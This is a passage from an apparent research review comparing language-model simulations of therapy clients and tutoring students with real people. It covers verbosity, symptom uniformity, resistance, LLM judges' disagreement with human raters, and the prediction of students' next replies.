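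*Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets counsellors correct the simulated client themselves. A counsellor writes a scenario based on a past case, talks to the client, and praises, criticises or rewrites its replies. A model turns this feedback into general rules, such as responding to encouragement with hesitation. In early tests, 20% of GPT-4's replies broke the rules or sounded wrong in context. For example, the client might hesitate when nobody had encouraged it. The final system therefore turns each rule into yes-or-no questions, checks which ones apply at that point in the conversation, and rewrites any reply that fails.

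Each of 25 counsellors made two simulated clients, one from a scenario alone and one with rules added. The scenario-only clients were too articulate and cooperative, even when the counsellor had described them as reluctant or not talkative. The counsellors rated their clients with rules 0.80 points higher for authenticity on a seven-point scale. Five counsellors who read the transcripts without knowing which clients had rules rated those with rules only 0.31 points higher. The second figure is more trustworthy because the first came from counsellors who knew which client followed their own rules. The five judges also rated even the clients with rules below 2.5 out of 7 for challenging the counsellor.

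Some of the rules contradicted each other. Counsellors told 12 of the simulated clients to ask for advice and 3 not to look for solutions. In the early tests, counsellors had found it hard to say what "realistic" meant, because real clients vary so much. One set of rules can make a single simulated client convincing, but a realistic population needs different rules for different clients.

### Length, vocabulary and speed of improvement

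Hoang and colleagues tested both systems in PSI-Bench, using GPT-4.1 mini and six open models from the Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families. For each of 1,398 human conversations related to depression, they gave the simulator a profile of the human client and had it talk to a model counsellor for up to 16 turns. They compared the simulated and human clients on five dimensions: length, vocabulary, emotional tone, progress through therapy, and words associated with depression.

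The score for length uses this formula, where s is the simulated clients' average number of words and h is the human clients' average:

score = 100 × exp(−|ln(s / h)|)

This is the same as dividing the smaller average by the larger one and multiplying by 100, so a client who writes twice as much as a person scores 50, as does one who writes half as much. Human clients averaged 18.24 words per message, and Patient-Ψ clients running on Qwen2.5-72B averaged 63.91:

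100 × 18.24 / 63.91 ≈ 28.5

Their sentences averaged 9.16 and 17.63 words, for a score of 52.0. The length score is the mean of the two scores, about 40, though the paper's main results give 42.9, presumably from slightly different counts. This combination was the least wordy of the 14 combinations of system and model. Roleplay-doh clients running on gpt-oss-120b averaged 319 words per message.

Length also affects the score for words associated with depression, which include "always" and "never", words for hopelessness, and hesitations. About 34% of human messages contained at least one, compared with up to 93% of simulated messages, even though human clients used more of them per thousand words. A long message has more chances to include one, so a wordy simulator loses points on this score as well as for length.

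To measure progress, Hoang and colleagues had a model label each client message as "problem", "transition", "change" or filler. In the problem stage, clients describe their distress without much insight. Simulated clients began to leave this stage by about turn 3, while more than 40% of human clients' messages remained in it throughout the first 16 turns. The simulated clients' tone also became clearly more positive by the fourth turn. Human clients' tone was more mixed, with 30 to 50% of their messages neutral at any given turn.

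The counsellor was also a model, which may have made the clients improve faster. The results were similar with a second counsellor model, trained on psychotherapists' preferences, but neither run included a human counsellor. Clients played by language models don't always improve quickly. The two-agent clients that Gong and colleagues generated had the opposite problem and mostly stayed distressed.

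Simulated clients also varied less from one another in vocabulary diversity, which was measured as the average number of words a speaker uses before repetition lowers the share of distinct words to 72%. Human clients averaged 66 words, with a standard deviation of 24. The simulators' averages ranged from 58 to 118, but their standard deviations were only 7 to 10. Some of the difference in spread is probably noise, because the measure is less stable for short texts and sixteen human messages contain about 290 words on average, compared with at least 1,000 for the simulated clients.

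Hoang and colleagues' scores show that the choice of system mattered more than model size, but not that it mattered more than the choice of model, as they conclude. With the same model, Patient-Ψ beat Roleplay-doh by an average of 8 points out of 100, and the two were nearly tied on Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the model moved the score by up to 15 points within Patient-Ψ and up to 22 within Roleplay-doh. Model size had no consistent effect. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored highest with Patient-Ψ, and gpt-oss-20b beat gpt-oss-120b with both systems.

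The comparison may also be unfair to Roleplay-doh, which depends on counsellors refining each client in conversation. It's very unlikely that they did this for 1,398 clients. PSI-Bench didn't include a plain role prompt, so it can't show how much either system improves on one.

### Acted and crowd-sourced conversations

The human conversations in PSI-Bench may not be a good guide to how depressed clients talk. About two-thirds are chats between crowd workers, taken from ESConv, and the rest are transcripts of counselling videos, many of them acted, as Hoang and colleagues acknowledge.

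This matters more for some findings than for others. People in spoken therapy may talk for longer than crowd workers type, but the real clients in Qiu and Lan's text sessions also wrote short messages, and simulated clients in PSI-Bench wrote 3.5 to 17 times as much as the human ones. The comparison with ESConv probably understates how much faster simulated clients improve than real ones, because ESConv overrepresents successful chats and its clients should therefore improve faster than most.

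The finding on neutral messages is much less certain. Crowd workers make small talk, transcribed speech is full of words like "okay", and many of the clients in the acted videos weren't very upset. A depressed person in a real session might well sound less neutral than these speakers. The evidence that simulated clients are too alike also needs a better comparison group, since differences between crowd workers may not reflect differences between people with depression.

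### Real symptoms and the average patient

*The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated clients with real people using answers to symptom questionnaires. On the PHQ-9, people report how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The human answers come from 41,714 adults in a US health survey and 2,359 older Chinese adults entering a depression trial. Six other samples cover anxiety, post-traumatic stress, eating disorders and other conditions.

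Seventeen models filled in the questionnaires 50 times in each of nine conditions. Most prompts described the client in a single line, for example by telling the model that it was a person living with moderately severe depression. The researchers then compared simulated answers with real answers that had the same total score.

Two people with the same total score can have very different symptoms. The paper measures this variety by adding up the differences between two people's answers, item by item, and averaging the result over pairs with the same total. For example, if two people each have three symptoms nearly every day but share none of them, both score 9 and their answers differ by 18 points. Two simulated clients who answer "several days" to all nine questions also score 9, but their answers don't differ at all.

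By this measure, real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated ones, depending on the model and questionnaire. At PHQ-9 totals of 15 to 24, over 99% of simulated clients and roughly half of real respondents reported all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts.

The paper attributes this to models giving each symptom the level typical of the severity named in the prompt. A client with "moderate" depression would then answer 2 to every question and score 18, above the moderate range of 10 to 14. The models' median total was 17 for moderate depression and 12 for mild depression, where the range ends at 9. Two models also scored above the mild range at least 94% of the time when told only that their daily life was mildly affected, so the high scores are probably not due only to models interpreting "mild depression" as a clinical diagnosis, which would justify a higher score.

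The paper also derives a limit on how much simulated clients can vary. Writing H for entropy, the limit is:

H(answers) ≤ H(persona) + Σ H(answer to each item | persona)

Simulated clients' answers can vary only because their personas differ or because the answers given under each persona are partly random. Naming one of four severities adds at most 2 bits of variety. The models' answers added another 0.29 to 0.73 bits per item, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real people. Over nine items, that is equivalent to at most 6 to 97 equally likely sets of answers for the models, and about 1,300 to 12,500 for people.

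Longer personas should therefore help, but they helped less than one might expect. The table shows the median for seven models on the PHQ-9.

| What the prompt contained | Variety, as a share of real respondents' |
|---|---|
| One line naming the severity | 16% |
| The same line and a short biography | 23% |
| The same line and a reminder that people differ | 29% |
| A target total instead of a severity | 35% |
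| Intake forms from CACTUS | 39% |
| Detailed personas written with clinical psychologists | 41% |
| Five real answer sheets as examples | 48% |

Adding the client's negative thought and thinking errors to the CACTUS forms didn't help (37%). These two items are only a small part of a Patient-Ψ diagram, so the result doesn't show how a full diagram would do. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help either, and none of the 52 configurations tested exceeded 57%.

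Some of the variety in people's answers could come from careless answering, but making the models more random wouldn't make them realistic. In real people, certain symptoms tend to occur together. The simulated answers reproduced this pattern less well than other human samples did, and adding enough random noise to make them as varied as people's answers almost destroyed the pattern.

People are better than language models at pretending to be ill. In one small study, 39 uninjured students had to fake an injury to get a reduction in tuition fees, and filled in a questionnaire on post-traumatic stress. They answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores. Models playing an injured student did so at most 37% as often. The students who were pretending apparently understood that patients don't have every symptom.

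The same uniformity appeared in conversation. Seven models played clients in interviews that covered the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, and two models rated the transcripts. With one-line personas, at least 97.5% of the clients appeared to have all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts. When the researchers gave the model a real person's answers as private background, the interviews recovered half to two-thirds of the variety in those answers.

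Using real profiles matters when testing a diagnostic program, because clients with one-line personas had almost every symptom. With them, a program that reported every symptom as present would look as good as one that used the clients' answers. Clients with real profiles lacked about 19% of the eight symptoms, enough to tell the two programs apart. However, the interviews followed a fixed script and did not include Patient-Ψ or Roleplay-doh.

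### Clients who hold things back

Another approach is to control what a client is willing to reveal. In *PatientAct*, Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) argue that simulated clients cooperate too readily partly because the prompt contains their whole profile from the start. Their system sets how much trust the client needs before revealing each piece of information. Dana might mention her poor sleep straight away but keep back a childhood memory of being mocked for a bad mark.

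The client's trust runs from 1 to 4 and starts at 2.5, and an exchange can raise or lower it by 0.25 or 0.5. Before each reply, the model chooses the client's emotional reaction and what the client will do. If the counsellor approaches a guarded subject too early, the client may say very little, change the subject or become defensive.

Sabour and colleagues compared PatientAct with Patient-Ψ and two other systems. All four ran on GPT-4o and talked to the same simulated counsellor for 15 turns. Annotators with a background in psychology rated 80 of the conversations without knowing which system produced them. PatientAct scored 3.82 out of 5 for believable resistance, against 3.15 for the best of the others. For overall realism, it scored 4.15 against 3.52. In one example, a Patient-Ψ client explained the central problem in her relationship by turn 4, while the PatientAct client avoided the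 first emotional question, opened up a little at turn 7 and then became guarded again.

Removing the trust levels lowered the rating for the pace of disclosure from 4.15 to 3.22. Putting the full profile in the prompt lowered the rating for resistance from 3.82 to 2.78. Models seem to reveal private information too readily when it is in the prompt, whatever else the prompt contains. The study had no human clients for comparison, though, so the ratings reflect the annotators' expectations of clients.

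Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyCLIENT*, based client resistance on real sessions instead. They extracted the sequence of client behaviours from 324 Chinese counselling dialogues, including moments when clients defended themselves or changed the subject. At each turn, the model receives the next behaviour in the sequence and an anonymised version of what the real client said. Experts confused these clients with human ones about 95% of the time, a much better result than for most simulators. But the sequence is largely fixed before the counsellor says anything, so a client can be convincing without responding much to the counsellor. Gong and colleagues found the same weakness in other simulations.

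### Language models as judges of realism

The experts in the Patient-Ψ study rated its simulated clients' fidelity at 4.10 out of 5 and preferred them to a plain GPT-4 client. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B rated the same conversations at 3.53 and 3.06, and both preferred the plain GPT-4 client.

Newer language models have similar problems as judges. Sabour and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate their conversations using the same guidelines as the human annotators. The table includes a version of PatientAct without the steps that choose the client's reaction, behaviour and form of resistance. Each cell gives the human rating, then GPT-5.4's.

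| | Patient-Ψ | PatientAct | PatientAct without these steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.98 / 4.40 | 4.37 / 4.35 | 4.15 / 4.42 |
| Pace of disclosure | 3.65 / 4.60 | 4.15 / 4.42 | 3.75 / 4.75 |
| Resistance | 3.02 / 2.98 | 3.82 / 3.25 | 2.98 / 3.45 |
| Emotional authenticity | 3.83 / 4.12 | 4.15 / 4.17 | 3.65 / 4.35 |
| Overall realism | 3.52 / 3.60 | 4.15 / 3.85 | 3.55 / 3.92 |

People rated the full system higher than the reduced version on all five measures, while GPT-5.4 preferred the reduced version on all five. A developer who relied on GPT-5.4 would have removed steps that made the clients more convincing to people. Human and model ratings correlated only weakly, at 0.09 to 0.37. This is partly because the annotators agreed only moderately with one another, but random disagreement wouldn't produce such a consistent reversal.

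Sabour and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 may favour text that resembles the usual style of GPT models. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 also preferred the plain GPT-4 client. Judges may instead reward clients for explaining themselves clearly, which real clients often don't do.

Models do better when the task is to identify what a client expressed. GPT-4 correctly picked the situation behind a Patient-Ψ client's conversation from five options 97% of the time. In PSI-Bench, the model's labels for stage and emotional tone agreed well with the majority view of mental health professionals (Cohen's kappa 0.70 and 0.73). PSI-Bench uses a model only for these labels and calculates realism by comparing the results with human conversations.

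Its rankings also agreed strongly with the judgement of 20 professionals (kappa = 0.82), but the test was fairly easy. The professionals compared only simulators at least four places apart in the ranking, and they saw a human conversation with the same profile before choosing. They also read only the first three client messages, which is enough to notice that a client writes too much but not to judge whether it recovers too fast over 16 turns.

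## Forty-nine mathematics lessons replayed by language models

*How Real Is AI Tutoring?* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, September 2025) tested a simulated teacher that had to teach, whereas the one in SimQuAC only had to answer questions from a text. The study gave GPT-4o the same mathematics problems that human volunteers had worked through with children. The simulated teacher asked slightly fewer questions than the volunteers and explained much more, and its simulated students gave factual answers about half as often as the children did. The prompts and the treatment of the transcripts probably account for some of these differences. But other studies, in which human and model teachers reply to the same student, also find that models ask fewer questions and tell the student more.

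### The volunteers and the three agents

The human teachers were university students who taught fifth-graders from a school in Xundian County, Yunnan, one to one over video calls for eight weeks. They had been trained in Socratic questioning, leading students to an answer through questions instead of giving it to them. The video software transcribed the calls, and a GPT model then polished the transcripts sentence by sentence. After screening, 49 dialogues remained, each about a single problem.

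For every dialogue, Li and colleagues extracted the problem and the core of the teacher's approach, and gave both to GPT-4o. The simulated lessons therefore started from a plan that a human teacher had used, which should have made them more like the real ones.

The design comes from *SocraticLM* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), where three agents produce each lesson. The teacher agent opens the lesson and works through a prepared list of guiding questions. Before each reply, the student agent chooses one of six student descriptions. Five describe a student with a weakness, such as misunderstanding the problem, calculating badly or having little interest in learning, and the sixth describes a student who is strong in everything. The teacher agent then drafts an answer, which a third agent, the "dean", checks and rewrites if it breaks the rules of Socratic teaching.

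In one example, a girl read 12 pages yesterday and twice as many today, but the student says she read 12 today. The teacher drafts a question asking for the result of 12 times 2. The dean decides that this skips over the student's mistake and changes the question to how many pages the girl would have read today. The student agent sees only the approved version.

These prompts contain example replies, so the simulation isn't zero-shot. The student agent also chooses a description separately for each reply, so the same child can be confused in one message and excellent in the next.

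Liu and colleagues built the system to produce training data. They generated 35,000 dialogues with GPT-4 and used them to fine-tune a model with 6 billion parameters. In blind comparisons, annotators preferred the fine-tuned model's replies 24 percentage points more often than they preferred GPT-4's. But the students in those dialogues were all simulated, so the result can't show whether the lessons resemble real ones.

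### Coding each move

Researchers often describe classroom talk as a repeating sequence of three moves. The teacher initiates (usually with a question), the student responds, and the teacher gives feedback. Li and colleagues divided these moves into ten subtypes.

In an invented lesson, a child must work out how much fence goes round a garden 8 metres long and 5 metres wide. The teacher asks what the child needs to find (questioning), and the child says, "The perimeter" (factual response). The teacher says, "Well done" (feeding back), and suggests looking at the sides opposite the two already known (hint). The child says "mm" (minimal response). The teacher points out that opposite sides of a rectangle are equal (explaining) and tells the child to add 8, 5, 8 and 5 (instructing).

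The other subtypes are modelling, where the teacher demonstrates a method for the child to copy; interpretive responses, where the child gives reasons; and refusals, which include silence and "I don't know".

Two researchers coded the human dialogues independently and agreed well (Cohen's kappa 0.82). They used these codes to fine-tune BERT, a small language model. BERT then coded the simulated dialogues, and people checked its output. The table shows each subtype's average share of the moves in a dialogue.

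| | Human lessons | Simulated lessons | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation: questioning | 33.9% | 30.2% | 0.002 |
| Initiation: hint | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0.163 |
| Initiation: modelling | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.595 |
| Response: factual | 17.8% | 8.3% | <0.001 |
| Response: minimal | 14.7% | 22.3% | <0.001 |
| Response: interpretive | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.386 |
| Response: refusal | 0.8% | 2.4% | 0.012 |
| Feedback: feeding back | 13.6% | 7.5% | 0.002 |
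| Feedback: instructing | 13.8% | 16.9% | 0.112 |
| Feedback: explaining | 1.6% | 8.0% | <0.001 |

Questioning was the teacher's most common move in both sets, and its share differed by less than 4 percentage points. Explaining differed by five to one, but it is hard to separate from instructing, whose definition also covers explaining how or why something must be done. Together, the two subtypes make up 25% of moves in the simulated lessons and 15% in the human ones, so the simulated teacher did tell students more, by about 1.6 to one.

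The students differed more clearly. About 52% of the children's responses were factual and 43% were minimal, compared with 25% and 67% for the simulated students. The evidence on refusals is weaker, because the p-value of 0.012 came from one of ten tests.

Li and colleagues describe the tests as paired, comparing each simulated lesson with the human lesson on the same problem. But the published figures fit unpaired tests on about 45 dialogues a side, which suggests that a few of the 49 lessons dropped out of the analysis. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the significant results, because an unpaired test usually makes a real difference harder to detect.

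The overall shares of response and feedback did not differ significantly, which the paper takes as a sign that the model reproduces the basic interaction well. But the format would produce similar shares with almost any speakers. If a teacher comments on each answer and then asks the next question, initiation, response and feedback will each make up about a third of the moves, however little the student says.

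Human teachers also wrote longer turns than the simulated teacher, and the children's turns were shorter than the simulated students'. The result for teachers is unusual because models tend to be wordy. It probably comes from the prompts. The example replies in *SocraticLM* are short, and its simulated teachers average 30 words a turn.

### A map of which moves occur together

Li and colleagues then used epistemic network analysis (ENA), which measures how often different kinds of move occur close together. The analyst must first define "close". Analysts commonly slide a window of a few turns along the transcript and count every pair of codes inside it, a method that Siebert-Evenstone, Arastoopour Irgens and colleagues (2017) examine in *In Search of Conversational Grain Size*. A window with a question, a factual response and feedback contains three pairs, and adds one to the count for each.

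Ten codes make 45 possible pairs, so the program represents each dialogue as a list of 45 numbers. It scales these lists so that long dialogues don't dominate, then plots each dialogue as a point on two axes that summarise the numbers. Dialogues with similar combinations of moves appear close together.

The strongest connection in the human lessons was between questioning and factual responses, while in the simulated lessons it was between explaining and minimal responses. The average positions of the two sets were 1.97 standard deviations apart on the horizontal axis and did not differ significantly on the vertical axis. If the horizontal positions in each set follow a bell curve, someone could use them alone to tell human from simulated dialogues about 84% of the time.

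The map partly reflects how common each move is, though, which the table already shows. Factual responses are twice as common in the human lessons, so they would appear near questions more often even if the moves came in random order. Shuffling the moves within each dialogue and redrawing the map would show how much of the difference depends on their order. Gong and colleagues used similar shuffles to test whether simulated clients respond to their counsellors.

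The axes may also exaggerate the gap. ENA software can draw the horizontal axis through the average positions of the two groups, which removes any average difference on the vertical axis, and the results fit this pattern. With so many pairs to choose from, an axis drawn this way would show some separation even between two random groups of lessons. The gap is too large for this to explain all of it, but 1.97 could well be too high.

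Li and colleagues call the two patterns a "question-factual response-feedback" loop and an "explanation-simplistic response" loop. The map can't show that either pattern is a loop, because ENA ignores order. Its connections have no direction, unlike those in ordered network analysis, as Tan, Swiecki and colleagues explain in *Epistemic Network Analysis and Ordered Network Analysis in Learning Analytics*. The map therefore looks the same whether the teacher explains because the student said only "mm" or the student says "mm" because the teacher has just explained.

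### Other explanations for the gap

Polishing the human transcripts could have removed some of the children's minimal replies. *TeachLM* used a model to delete interjections such as "yeah" and "uh-huh" when cleaning recordings of real tutoring. If the GPT model did the same to Li and colleagues' transcripts, the children would appear to give fuller answers than they did. To explain the whole difference in responses, however, it would have had to delete roughly two-thirds of the minimal replies, which seems a lot for a process meant to tidy sentences. The comparison of refusals is even more doubtful, because silence counts as a refusal and automatic transcripts don't usually record it.

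The automatic coder probably did not inflate the number of explanations counted in the simulated lessons. Only 1.6% of moves in the human lessons it was trained on were explanations, and a program trained on so few examples of a category tends to use it too rarely. It could more easily have misclassified the simulated students' answers, for example by labelling a short correct answer as minimal because a child would have phrased it differently. Li and colleagues do not report the coder's accuracy on simulated text.

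The agents' design may matter more. Most student descriptions in *SocraticLM* involve some weakness, and the dean's rules let the teacher explain directly when a student struggles with a concept. If Li and colleagues kept these instructions, the prompts encouraged explanations, minimal replies and refusals.

The volunteers' training could explain their extra questions. Most teachers lack this training, so the 4-point gap might disappear or reverse with them. The prompt for the simulated teacher also requires Socratic questioning, which makes the comparison fairly even in this respect, but it isn't a comparison with ordinary teaching.

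Models also played both roles. The teacher may have explained too much because the student said so little, or the student may have had nothing to add because the teacher had explained everything. Finding out which happened would require human and model teachers to reply to the same student.

### Human and model teachers with the same student

Kucheria, Sawhney and Hellas (2025), in *Comparing Behavioral Patterns of LLM and Human Tutors*, made this comparison with a set of Italian lessons in which three crowd workers had each replied to the same student messages. They then had three models reply to those messages. Hints made up about 45% of the actions of both humans and models. Questions made up 21.5% of the human tutors' actions but only 7.3% of GPT-4o's and 6.8% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Llama 3.1 405B's mix of actions was closer to that of the human tutors.

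GPT-4o also did more in each reply. Only 31.5% of its replies contained a single action, compared with 71.8% of the human tutors' replies. Allowing for this, it asked about 13 questions per 100 replies, while the tutors asked about 28. Both were responding to identical student messages, so a simulated teacher's tendency to ask fewer questions doesn't depend on having a simulated student who says little, at least with GPT-4o.

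Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, compared how expert tutors, novice tutors and seven language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, replied to the same student mistakes in 296 mathematics dialogues. The novices replied in only 76 of them. The models pressed students less than the experts did to explain their reasoning, and wrote longer, more polite replies. Yet annotators rated the larger models nearly as highly as the experts for finding the mistake and guiding the student, and well above the novices.

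The finding on reasoning is more reliable than a similar one on pressing students to check their accuracy, because the program that detected pressing for accuracy did little better than chance, even on the replies it scored highest and lowest. Some of the students were also models, because part of the data comes from MathDial, which *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes as having simulated students with assigned misconceptions.

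In *TeachLM*, models taught a simulated student that had been fine-tuned on real students' turns. Human tutors averaged 72 words a turn, while most models averaged 150 to 300. In turns that contained questions, human tutors asked 1.5 on average, and the models typically asked three or four. A model can therefore ask more questions in a single turn than a person does, even if it devotes less of the lesson to questioning. Fine-tuning GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on real tutoring brought both turn length and the number of questions per turn closer to the human figures.

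Models may also question students less because students ask them for answers. In *From Bots to Mentors* (2026), 35 Chinese undergraduates got help with a writing task from an AI and 31 got it from a teacher. The AI mostly made direct suggestions, while the teachers gave more hints and reformulated more of what students wrote. But students' requests dominated the conversations with the AI, so it may have been direct partly because they wanted it to be.

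Zhang, Ross and colleagues, in *When Help is Unhelpful*, tested whether a different prompt would help. Experienced teachers read transcripts of real online mathematics tutoring and marked 1,536 moments when the tutor should have supported the student or demanded more. At such moments, a model with the conversation so far in its prompt then replaced the human tutor for three turns.

When simply told to tutor well, models often helped too much and rarely pushed capable students to explain an answer or try something harder. They did substantially better with a prompt that described the trade-off between support and challenge, but then relied on a fairly narrow set of tutoring moves. A better prompt for the teacher might therefore close some of the gap in Li and colleagues' study.

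The simulated student was harder to make realistic. Claude Opus 4.6 played the role using a description of the real student and the full original transcript, including what the real student said later in the lesson. In pilot runs, the simulated student still learned more easily than a real one would.

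## Predicting what a real student says next

A stricter test of a simulated student is to stop a real tutoring chat after a tutor's message, have a model write the student's reply, and compare it with the real one. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues did this in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (January 2026). With a plain role prompt, GPT-4.1 made the same kind of move as the real student in 50.0% of turns. The best model fine-tuned on real students' messages did so in 68.4%. None of the methods was good at reproducing the students' mistakes. These scores are hard to judge, though, because a student could often have said several different things.

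### The task and the chats

Call the tutor's messages t₁, t₂ and so on, and the student's replies s₁, s₂ and so on. To simulate reply number i, the model receives a prompt P, the mathematics question q and the chat so far:

simulated sᵢ = model(P, q, t₁, s₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, sᵢ₋₁, tᵢ)

The earlier student messages are always the real ones, even where the model predicted something else. This tests every method on the same situations, which makes the comparison fair. But the model never continues from its own replies, so the test can't detect problems that build up over a conversation, such as a misconception that disappears halfway through.

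The chats come from Eedi, an online learning platform where UK students can message a trained tutor while working on a multiple-choice mathematics question. *PIIvot* (Zent, Smith and Woodhead, 2025) describes the method for removing personal details from them. Scarlatos and colleagues dropped 60 chats, mostly because the question relied on a missing image or had a similar fault. They used 1,147 of the rest for training, 382 for choosing settings and 382 for the test. The chats average 23 messages. Student messages average 4.1 words and tutor messages 14.8, and 62% of student messages have three words or fewer.

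### The simulated students

The plain prompt tells GPT-4.1 to act as much like a student as possible, to avoid overly long messages and to let the teacher guide it. It leaves open whether the student already knows how to solve the problem. Four other methods add something to this prompt:

- a personality description, which rates the student as low, neutral or high on each of five standard traits, such as extraversion
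- an example, which is the training chat whose summary is most similar to a summary of the current one
- the scoring criteria, which a reasoning model, GPT-5 mini, considers before it writes a reply
- a summary of how the real student behaves in this chat, including typical mistakes and writing style

The last of these is called the "oracle" because it gives the model information about what the student will do. The personality description and the example also leak information, because both depend on the complete chat, including the reply the model is supposed to predict.

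The fine-tuned students are two small open models from Meta, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, trained to write the student messages in the training chats. Both were then trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each model wrote four replies to the same message, a program scored them on the measures below, and the training made higher-scoring replies more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

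### Seven measures and one reply

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Dialogue act | Whether both replies attempt an answer, express confusion, ask for information, acknowledge the tutor or go off topic |
| Correctness | Whether both replies are right or both are wrong, if the real student was responding to a mathematical task |
| Error | Whether both replies make the same mistake, if the real one is wrong |
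| Knowledge | Whether both replies change an estimate of the student's skills by a similar amount |
| Meaning | The cosine similarity of the two replies' embeddings |
| Wording | The words that both replies contain in the same order (a measure called ROUGE-L) |
| Tutor's response | How well the simulated reply predicts what the real tutor wrote next |

In one chat, the student has to find the missing number in 5/8 × ? = 1/6. The student suggests using the inverse, and the tutor asks what that would be. The right step is to divide 1/6 by 5/8, but the student has it backwards and writes "5/8 divided by 1/6?" Four simulated replies received the following scores.

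| | Plain prompt | Reasoning model | Llama 8B, fine-tuned | Llama 8B, fine-tuned with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | "So, would I divide 1/6 by 5/8?" | A full solution, ending in 4/15 | "5/8" | "5/8 divided by 1/6" |
| Dialogue act | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Knowledge | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Meaning | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Wording | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
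| Tutor's response | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The plain prompt's reply loses one point because it is correct and another because its dialogue act doesn't match the student's. The program classed the reply as a request for information and the student's own question as an attempted answer.

For the wording score, the program splits each reply at spaces and punctuation. The real reply then has six pieces (5, 8, divided, by, 1, 6) and the plain prompt's reply has nine. The longest sequence that appears in the same order in both has two pieces, such as "5, 8". The score is twice that length divided by the total number of pieces:

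2 × 2 / (6 + 9) ≈ 0.27

The knowledge score is meant to detect differences that the correctness score misses. A program estimates the student's mastery of each relevant skill and sorts the change after each reply into one of five bins, numbered 0 to 4. In the fractions chat, the real reply fell into bin 4 for every skill and the plain prompt's reply averaged 3, so the score is 1 − (4 − 3)/4, or 0.75. In another chat, the real student answered "c", which could be a lucky guess, while the simulated student wrote "6/10", which shows some working. Both answers were right, but the knowledge score was only 0.67.

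The reasoning model got a perfect knowledge score in that chat by solving the whole problem, although the student had got the first step wrong. Scarlatos and colleagues explain that the program learned to predict whether the student will get the next question right. A wrong answer usually leads to an easier question, and a complete solution leaves nothing more to ask, so both can raise the estimate. The program is also not very accurate, and given one correct reply and one incorrect reply, it would rate the correct one as more likely to be right only about 66% of the time. Choosing two bins at random would give an average knowledge score of 0.6, so 0.8 is less impressive than it looks.

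The tutor measure is no better in this example. It gave the same score to a reply that nearly copied the student's and to one that divided the fractions in the correct order. The smaller Llama model's reply, "8/5", scored slightly higher than both. The first three measures are cruder but much easier to interpret.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

These are the average scores on the test chats.

| | Same act | Same correctness | Same error | Knowledge | Meaning | Wording |
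|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Personality description | 52.7% | 60.4% | 3.1% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Retrieved example | 50.9% | 59.9% | 3.2% | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Reasoning model | 57.6% | 58.7% | 0.9% | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 51.0% | 67.6% | 18.7% | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3B, fine-tuned | 66.5% | 55.6% | 8.2% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
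| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.6% | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned with DPO | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

The scores for the tutor's response are all between 0.19 and 0.20.

Fine-tuning helped most with matching the student's dialogue act (the kind of reply) and style. GPT-4.1 is far more capable than either Llama, so the fine-tuned models' lead must come from training on these students' writing. Even the oracle, which was given a description of the student's habits, matched the dialogue act about as rarely as the plain prompt did.

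Some of the fine-tuned models' advantage comes from the opening messages. The fine-tuned models learned from the training chats that these are mostly greetings, while a prompted model has nothing to base a prediction on at that point. Later in the chats, the fine-tuned models still led on most measures, but by less.

The prompted students wrote too much and too neatly. Replies from the version given an example chat averaged 10.9 words, compared with 4.1 for real students. When one tutor suggested entering the answer, the real student wrote "yes", a fine-tuned model wrote "yes thank you", and the reasoning model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." Prompted students also asked for information more often than real students did and made less small talk.

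The fine-tuned models had the opposite faults. They rarely asked for information, and the best one averaged only 2.3 words per reply. They also sounded much the same whichever student they were playing, whereas some real students were chatty and others sounded helpless throughout.

The second round of training added little, even though it rewarded the models for scoring well on the same measures that the test used. It slightly reduced the share of students' errors that the models reproduced. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models so rarely made the same mistake as the student that there were few good examples to reward.

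Based on the error percentages, real students gave about 900 wrong replies in the test chats. The plain prompt reproduced about 20 of these mistakes, the reasoning model about 8 and the oracle about 170. The oracle's summary describes the student's mistakes but not necessarily when each one occurs, which may be why the oracle still missed four out of five.

### Why prompted students score well on correctness

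Correctness is the only one of these measures on which all the prompted models beat all the fine-tuned ones. The prompted models did so by answering correctly most of the time, as the real students did. This doesn't mean the models could predict when a student would make a mistake.

Suppose that real students get 60 of 100 questions right. A simulated student who is always right will match them on 60. One who is also right 60% of the time, but on unrelated questions, will match on only 52:

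0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

The first simulator gets the better score, even though only the second has a realistic success rate. In the actual results, the fine-tuned models' mix of right, wrong and conversational replies was closer to the real students', but these models were also right more often than the students were.

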